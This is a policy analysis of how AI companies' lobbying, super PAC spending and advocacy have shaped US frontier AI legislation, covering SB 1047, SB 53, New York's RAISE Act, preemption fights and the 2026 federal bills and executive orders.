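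Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen of those were civil society groups and ten were businesses. However, 64% of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone do not give industry control over the information regulators receive. That seems right, but counting citations misses the companies' main advantage, which is that they know things about their unreleased models that no outsider can look up, and can assert them without citing anything. The study also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the proposals had not led to regulation.

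Research on other industries gives mixed answers about whether spending on influence works. Tran and colleagues cite Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love. Agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments from well-funded groups only to reject them, and Love thinks they do this to protect their rules in court.

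### What the companies spend on lobbying

Meta regularly reports the highest quarterly spending on federal lobbying of any technology company, but Anthropic's spending has grown much faster. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | Q3 2025, $m | Q1 2026, $m | Q2 2026, $m | Among its subjects in 2026 |
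|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | Children's online safety, copyright, chips |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | AI in education, tax, copyright, cloud computing |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Export controls, safety standards, military procurement |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Copyright, cybersecurity, privacy, infrastructure |
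| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.3 | under 2.0 | Export controls |

The 2025 column combines figures from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Most of the second-quarter figures for 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's figure is only an upper bound, because *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken Nvidia by spending $1.97 million.

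In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, Amazon $18 million and Google $13 million. These totals add later quarters to earlier counts by Axios (2025). Anthropic spent $3.1 million, and OpenAI roughly the same. The larger companies' totals cover far more than AI. Axios noted in July 2025 that Amazon, for example, also lobbied on satellites, music licensing and telehealth.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 22% from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but press figures for that quarter add up to less than $5.2 million.

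The same discrepancy appears a year earlier. The watchdog's $7.5 million was nearly 60% above the third quarter of 2025, which implies about $4.7 million for that quarter, while the press figures add up to $3.8 million. A gap of a fifth or more in both periods suggests a difference in method. One likely cause is double counting, because a company's own report should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees again. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a public database, avoids this by counting only the larger of the two figures. If the watchdog added them together, the three companies spent about $6 million in the third quarter of 2026, though the growth rates would still be about right.

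Counts can also differ in which parts of a company they include. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios gave $2.9 million for Google, while the campaign group Issue One gave $4.1 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Microsoft and Nvidia figures for that quarter also come from Issue One's list, as reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

These sums are small for the companies. The $2 million Anthropic spent in the second quarter was about 0.01% of its third-quarter revenue. Even so, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). But AI is a modest part of lobbying in Washington. The record $130 million spent on AI lobbying in 2025 was about 2% of the $5.3 billion that LegiList counts for all subjects.

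The filings list the subjects companies lobby on but not the positions they take, so a conflict between companies may not show up in them. Nvidia and Anthropic both lobby on export controls, for instance, but Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, whereas Anthropic has publicly argued for stricter limits. Nvidia has recently had more success. It won approval to sell AI chips to China, and legislators dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill, as Bloomberg Government reported. Its lobbying may have helped, though some officials already believed that exports would keep other countries dependent on American technology.

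Rising lobbying spending can also be a sign of trouble rather than influence. Anthropic's lobbying grew during its dispute with the Pentagon, and in early 2026 it covered supply-chain risk and acceptable-use policies, among other subjects. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take models offline. A simple comparison of money and results would make it look as if lobbying had hurt the company, when it had hired more help because it was already losing.

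### Super PACs copy the crypto industry

AI investors borrowed their election strategy from Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake supports friendly candidates in both parties, and its advertisements rarely mention crypto. It gives fairly small sums to many candidates who are almost certain to win and spends heavily against a few prominent opponents. In 2024 its main target was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and it claimed credit when he lost.

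Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, started in August 2025. It funds American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats, and it later added a committee for candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. The network's committees say they support a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" that keeps America ahead. The network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

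Almost all of the network's money came from a few donors. By late April, Andreessen Horowitz had given $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each. These figures come from a complaint to the Federal Election Commission by the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that wants stricter limits on money in politics. The Revolving Door Project, another watchdog, puts Brockman's gifts to the network at $50 million or more.

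The totals depend heavily on whether personal gifts are counted. Public Citizen found that Big Tech and AI corporations had spent $60 million on the midterms, including $50.1 million for Leading the Future. The $50.1 million matches the combined gifts from Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity, an AI company that gave $100,000, and leaves out the Brockmans' gifts. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes individuals and puts the total from AI developers and their leading backers at more than $180 million.

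Even that total leaves out some money. Leading the Future has a sister 501(c)(4), Build American AI. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group has run advertisements asking people to help the industry "beat China" by sharing their contact details. Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, but the group's other funding sources are not public.

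On the other side of this fight, Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI, according to the New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Some legislators suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Whatever its motive, Anthropic is trying to buy influence just as its opponents are, and its donations deserve the same scrutiny.

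Meta set up its own committees, including Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them, according to Issue One (2025). The committees focus on state politics, which makes sense for Meta because the states have passed the main laws on frontier AI and a state legislative race costs much less than a Senate race.

These donors do not act as a single group. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that the White House was unhappy with Leading the Future for supporting Democrats as well as Republicans, although Andreessen and Brockman also gave to Trump's causes. In response, Trump's allies turned to a separate nonprofit, Innovation Council.

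The Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint concerns how the network spent its money. 97% of Think Big's spending and about 95% of American Mission's had gone to two companies formed on the same day in October 2025. Both companies used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website, and at least one was registered in Delaware. The complaint alleges that they are shells that hide which firms really made and placed the advertisements. The companies received the money, so they do not conceal donors. But if the allegation is true, outsiders have lost one way to detect illegal coordination between a super PAC and a candidate, which is to notice that both use the same consultants.

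### The Bores race and the November results

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the state's safety law for frontier developers and ran for Congress in Manhattan. By early May 2026, the network had spent more than $2.4 million on advertisements against him. The New York Times, quoted in the complaint, described this as an attempt to make an example of him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

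One race with money on both sides cannot show what either side's money achieved. Earle reports that groups with ties to Anthropic mounted a $10 million effort to support Bores, including $3 million from Public First Action. Lasher was also a strong candidate in his own right, a former aide to the district's retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Other legislators may well have concluded, even so, that the AI industry removed a critic from national politics.

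*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million during the campaign, and that most of the money in races where it could have mattered backed losing candidates. The worst defeat was in Ohio, where the industry spent $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, so these results are better evidence about Fairshake than about Leading the Future.

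Fairshake nevertheless claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

A donor can have a high win rate without influencing any race. If Fairshake's money had no effect, its 74 favourites won anyway, and the 18 competitive races were coin tosses, its candidates would be expected to win 83 of 92 races, or 90%. By White's count, they won 84, or 91%. Any donor can raise its win rate by giving a little money to more safe candidates.

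The record in competitive races is more informative but still proves little. Fairshake's candidates won 10 of 18, which is consistent with an underlying success rate of anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A 50% win rate is also the wrong benchmark if Fairshake picked candidates who were slightly ahead or behind, or if their opponents raised more money in response. Measuring the money's effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it.

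About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed candidates who lost, so the network's record looks much worse when measured by dollars instead of races. It lost three of its four competitive general-election races. Crypto money did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of $48.5 million backed winners. This may be partly because primary voters cannot rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates, so advertising can influence them more. If so, AI networks will get more for their money in races like Bores's than in races like the one in Ohio.

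### What does the money buy?

The best evidence that political money works is about access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which an activist group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group mentioned the donations only to a randomly chosen set of offices. Those offices made members of Congress or senior staff available three to four times as often as the others. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference is hard to explain by anything other than knowledge of the donations.

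For AI executives, access is weaker evidence that donations work, because most officials would want to meet them anyway. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, making them its largest donors in 2025. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* dates the gift to September, but the Revolving Door Project notes that Brockman was already at the White House in January, when Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project involving OpenAI. The gift may have helped Brockman keep his access, but it doesn't explain how he first got it.

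By then, Altman had also given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Tools for Humanity, another company he co-founded, had given $5 million to MAGA Inc. a week before the inauguration, according to the Brennan Center. The government still delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model in 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, Axios reported. The government may have treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic because of the gifts from OpenAI's leaders, but Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's terms, and there is no way to separate the two explanations.

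Evidence that money changes votes is weak. In *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the opposite of the expected direction. They argued that government decisions are worth so much that companies would give far more if contributions reliably bought policy. The studies they reviewed predate super PACs, so the effect of a $50 million gift could be different. Still, in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though much of the industry wanted the ban.

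Lobbyists also do much of their work before any recorded vote. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington for four years. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to win, and on most issues nothing changed. That inertia helps opponents of federal safety rules. Anthropic, which wants such rules, and Leading the Future, which wants a federal law to override state laws, both have the harder task of getting Congress to act.

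Fear is the hardest form of influence to measure. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of its money, and that its defeats in November have weakened it. A super PAC with $100 million in the bank can influence hundreds of legislators while spending against only a few. If a legislator quietly drops a bill after watching the Bores race, that decision won't appear in voting or donation records. Money on the other side can reduce the fear, since a legislator who supports AI safeguards can now hope for help from Public First Action. It is therefore misleading to say, as the head of one AI safety group did to the Project On Government Oversight, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

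This spending can make sense for a company even when it is unlikely to change the outcome. If a law would cost the company $1 billion, a $10 million campaign pays for itself by lowering the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. That effect is far too small for any study of votes or elections to detect. Researchers can learn more by comparing drafts of a bill to see whether a requirement disappeared after a company objected to it.

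## Has company pressure changed AI safety legislation?

California's SB 1047 is the best bill for comparing a company's requests with the changes legislators made, because Anthropic put its requests in writing before the legislature amended the bill and then wrote again to assess the result. The record on other bills is less complete, and judging a company's influence on any bill also depends on who else wanted the same change.

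### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. An Assembly committee's analysis lists further duties, including risk assessments with outside audits, whistleblower protections, and identity checks on customers who rent large computing clusters. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee developers, and the state could sue over an inadequate protocol before anyone was harmed.

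In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would not support the bill without major changes. It mainly asked legislators to replace most enforcement before harm with liability afterwards. Developers would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it. The state could sue before harm occurred only if a developer had no plan, failed to carry it out, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

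Anthropic had a decent argument for this proposal. Its leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy, and the company still found many ambiguities in it during the first product launch it covered. Officials who had never built such a model could easily have required the wrong things. But Anthropic also conceded in the letter that private companies have too little reason to handle these risks well, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages. The proposal would have removed a clumsy protection against the worst disasters and relied on the threat of lawsuits, which works best for moderate ones.

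The legislature amended the bill in August, removing the Frontier Model Division and the criminal penalties for perjury. The new version required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The legislature refused to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, to drop the identity checks or to narrow the whistleblower protections. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

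The shutdown duty also stayed in the bill. Anthropic had not asked the committee to remove it, and an earlier amendment had limited it to model copies under the developer's control. That amendment addressed a complaint from companies such as Meta, which cannot switch off copies of the models they let anyone download.

Anthropic's letter almost certainly caused some of the August changes, since Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of its proposals. Others wanted changes too. In a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), a member of Congress supported only some of the bill's provisions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill as drafted would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, supported it.

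These concessions did not win over the opponents. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, but passed the weaker final version by only 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article on the act.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, he said the bill regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them, so it would have missed small models in dangerous uses while burdening large ones in harmless uses.

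That can't be the whole explanation, because a year later Newsom signed a law whose coverage also depends on a developer's size. He had his own reasons to worry about an industry based largely in California, and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had asked him not to sign. The companies got the result they wanted, but nobody outside the governor's office can say how much they influenced it.

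### SB 53 and the subpoenas

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the shutdown duty or the liability provisions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the law mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Anthropic had asked for the same deadline in 2024 and been refused. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

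OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined federal testing agreements or signed the European Union's code of practice. The final law lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own but does not include the broader exemption OpenAI requested. Legislators also dropped an outside-audit requirement that trade groups had opposed. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September.

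Wiener made the largest cuts before anyone lobbied on SB 53, by leaving the most disputed parts of SB 1047 out of the new bill. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener therefore had expert support for a lighter bill and a strong indication of what the governor would sign. If industry pressure contributed to the veto, it also contributed to SB 53's modest starting point, but comparing the drafts of SB 53 would not show this.

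Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, approves of this light touch but notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies with the law by publishing a bare-bones plan that describes its precautions only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more.

OpenAI also put pressure on the bill's supporters. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. The subpoena was part of OpenAI's legal fight with Musk, but it also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring plan. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

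Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. A litigant can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for a supposedly independent brief, but it is hard to see why that required a small nonprofit's messages about a state bill. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but they may discourage groups that can't afford a lawyer from working on the next bill.

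### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that the legislature amend it afterward.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed version, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
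| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |

Even the original fines were tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $30 million in four hours. The loss of the ban on dangerous releases matters more than the cut in penalties, because it was the only provision that stopped a developer from doing something profitable. The revenue test could also exempt a start-up that has spent billions of dollars of investors' money on a very capable model but has nothing to sell yet.

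Hochul pressed legislators to weaken the reporting duties and penalties, which brought the act closer to California's law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The AI super PAC network Leading the Future then supported the final act, although it later spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had backed the stronger version. The network's support is good evidence that the changes suited the industry. But Hochul also had a respectable reason to match California's law, because doing so would spare developers two different sets of rules. She signed the act about a week after President Trump threatened to penalise states with burdensome AI laws, so the companies were not the only source of pressure.

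In 2026 Illinois passed a law that resembles the other two on transparency but also requires independent audits, which the industry had persuaded California's legislators to drop a year earlier. Bullock doubts that the audits will achieve much, because developers choose and pay their own auditors and Illinois lacks the staff to supervise them.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption that March, and other technology companies and investors supported the idea. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. Bullock writes that the moratorium would have replaced those state laws with "essentially nothing".

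The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. This was a heavy defeat for the companies that wanted it, but the margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn failed. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had all campaigned against it, which gave Republican senators a reason to defy both the industry and the White House. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that Blackburn released her own draft in March 2026 that would override some state laws. She had evidently objected to the moratorium's version of preemption, not to the whole idea.

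Republican leaders tried again by attaching a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. They gave up in December 2025, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws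 like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

Legal pressure can change a law without a court ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law, mainly to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, though Colorado had already postponed the original law and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed it.

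Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill despite industry opposition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had opposed the bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

| Measure | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Abolish the Frontier Model Division (Anthropic) | Granted, but another agency took some of its powers |
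| | Limit lawsuits before harm (Anthropic) | Partly granted |
| | Allow 15 days to report incidents (Anthropic) | Refused, then adopted in SB 53 |
| | Do not enact the bill (OpenAI and others) | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Accept federal or European commitments instead (OpenAI) | Granted only for federal incident-reporting rules |
| | No outside audits (trade groups) | Granted, but Illinois later required audits |
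| RAISE Act (2025) | Veto or weaken it (trade groups) | Signed in a weaker form |
| State-law moratorium (2025) | Bar most state AI laws (much of the industry) | Senate refused, 99 to 1 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Veto (CCIA) | Refused |

Companies have weakened or delayed some duties, and they have lost some of the largest fights. The table can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the requests differ hugely in importance and it leaves out any bill that a legislator never introduced for fear of opposition. SB 1047's amendments are the only case in which the sponsor himself credited a company. In the other cases where companies got a change they wanted, a cautious governor could have reached the same view without them.

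SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the first version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Neither rule is in force. The duties that became law mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents, and the leading companies already had such plans. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. These laws still help, since a developer can now face a penalty for misleading the public about its plan. But they give a developer little reason to hold back a profitable model that it considers safe enough, even if outsiders disagree.

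The companies can fairly reply that some of the changes to SB 1047 fixed real faults. Anthropic pointed out that one passage might have prevented outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. The bill also regulated the prices of computing services, which had nothing to do with preventing catastrophe, and its identity checks duplicated federal rules. Smaller firms feared that adapting someone else's large model would make them responsible for it. The amended bill held them responsible only if they spent at least $10 million on the adaptation, which protected small firms with almost no loss of safety.

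There is also a respectable argument for waiting to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio and quoted in a California Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, says that early rules may turn out to be useless, but that waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. Anthropic suggested in August 2024 that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were clearer. That period has now begun, so unclear best practices should be a weaker reason to wait than they were then.

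Conflicting state rules are the industry's main argument for preemption. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that the group attributes to faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

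The count of bills also covers every use of AI. Only three states have laws aimed at frontier developers, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. For frontier safety, the patchwork is therefore a minor burden on some very rich companies, and small firms are mostly exempt. A start-up that sells hiring software in 20 states has a much stronger complaint.

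### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress can override state laws by setting a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum standard that states can exceed. A ceiling stops states from adding stricter rules, so companies that want a single set of rules need a ceiling.

Support for federal limits on state AI laws has shrunk over the past year and a half. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked nearly all such laws for ten years and offered no federal rules in return. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, in exchange for federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits.

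The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) presented this as moving the three state frontier laws to the federal level. But Bullock thought a court would probably read the clause more broadly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) listed a California law on disclosing training data among those at risk. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups, civil society and labour also objected.

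Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the idea in July and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). This version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning even that clause into a federal minimum that states could exceed.

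Meanwhile, the proposed federal duties grew. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. Neither California's nor New York's law goes that far, and the power to suspend internal use matters a great deal if the danger is an AI that escapes control before anyone sells it.

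Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, which over a full year is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's current annual revenue. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or about 4.5% of that revenue over a full year. A wilful violation would be a crime.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has weaknesses that developers could exploit. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company with high hopes for its product could justify running a large risk. A developer must also describe how it has responded, or intends to respond, to each correction its assessor recommends. But the section on assessments sets no fine for a response the assessor considers inadequate, and unless a catastrophe were imminent, the main penalty would be embarrassment.

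John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating a stronger bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report whose sources included a lobbyist involved in the talks. In mid-September, no text was public and the negotiators still disagreed over who would run the safety tests.

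Lobbying cannot easily explain why preemption became narrower and the proposed duties heavier, since most of the industry wanted the opposite. Events explain this better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, and Trahan wrote that this had persuaded her to work with Obernolte. The election probably contributed too, since Trahan proposed the floor about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers.

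On the same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy's support shows that some Republicans also want to protect their own states' laws.

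A federal floor would not settle every conflict. If a state law set a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but smaller fines, it would be unclear which was more protective, and companies would have good reason to ask a court to decide. There is also a good case for a narrow ceiling. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the expertise and authority to handle AI as a national security problem. He considers it a reasonable compromise to replace state laws on catastrophic risk with strong federal equivalents and leave all other state laws in place. Brad Carson, head of the Anthropic-funded group Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal approach.

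None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January.

Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide what comes to a vote, so a federal law that overrides stricter state laws but imposes few duties of its own has little chance. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. The new majority will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A federal minimum that leaves every stricter state law in place would be far from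 the "minimally burdensome national standard" the White House asked for in March.

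## Does the White House regulate AI companies or leave them to police themselves?

While Congress argued over bills, the White House made most federal AI policy. It has left companies to design and check their own safeguards, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to delay another. It has published no rule explaining when it will step in again.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

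After Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, his officials invited suggestions for a national AI plan, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent theirs in March 2025. OpenAI wanted freedom to train its models on copyrighted work. It also wanted federal law to override state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. Google wanted much the same, plus export rules that burdened American cloud companies less. Anthropic asked the government to test powerful models for national security risks and to tighten limits on chip exports. All three wanted more electricity for data centres.

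The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, applies mainly to the government itself and puts few duties on companies. It promised faster permits for data centres, which everyone had wanted, and government evaluation of frontier models, which suited Anthropic. The companies got less than they had asked for on state laws, because the plan only directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. It did not settle the copyright question. Days before the plan was published, the government had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China a chip that Anthropic wanted to restrict.

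The overlap between the companies' requests and the plan is weak evidence of influence. Before the companies sent in their suggestions, Trump had ordered a policy of American AI dominance in January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation of AI in a Paris speech in February. On the main point, the companies were asking for what officials already wanted.

### The June 2026 order

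The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model made that hands-off approach harder to defend. In May 2026 the White House gathered technology leaders to watch Trump sign an order on advanced AI, then abruptly withdrew it, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing for clients. Trump signed a new version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier plan had allowed for 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Companies had an interest in the shorter period, but that doesn't prove they brought about the change. Participation is voluntary, and one clause states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory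 licensing or approval before release.

That clause conceded very little, because the president could not have created a licensing scheme without a statute, and the order cites none. A critique in Just Security, a law and policy journal, made this point and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to run such a scheme.

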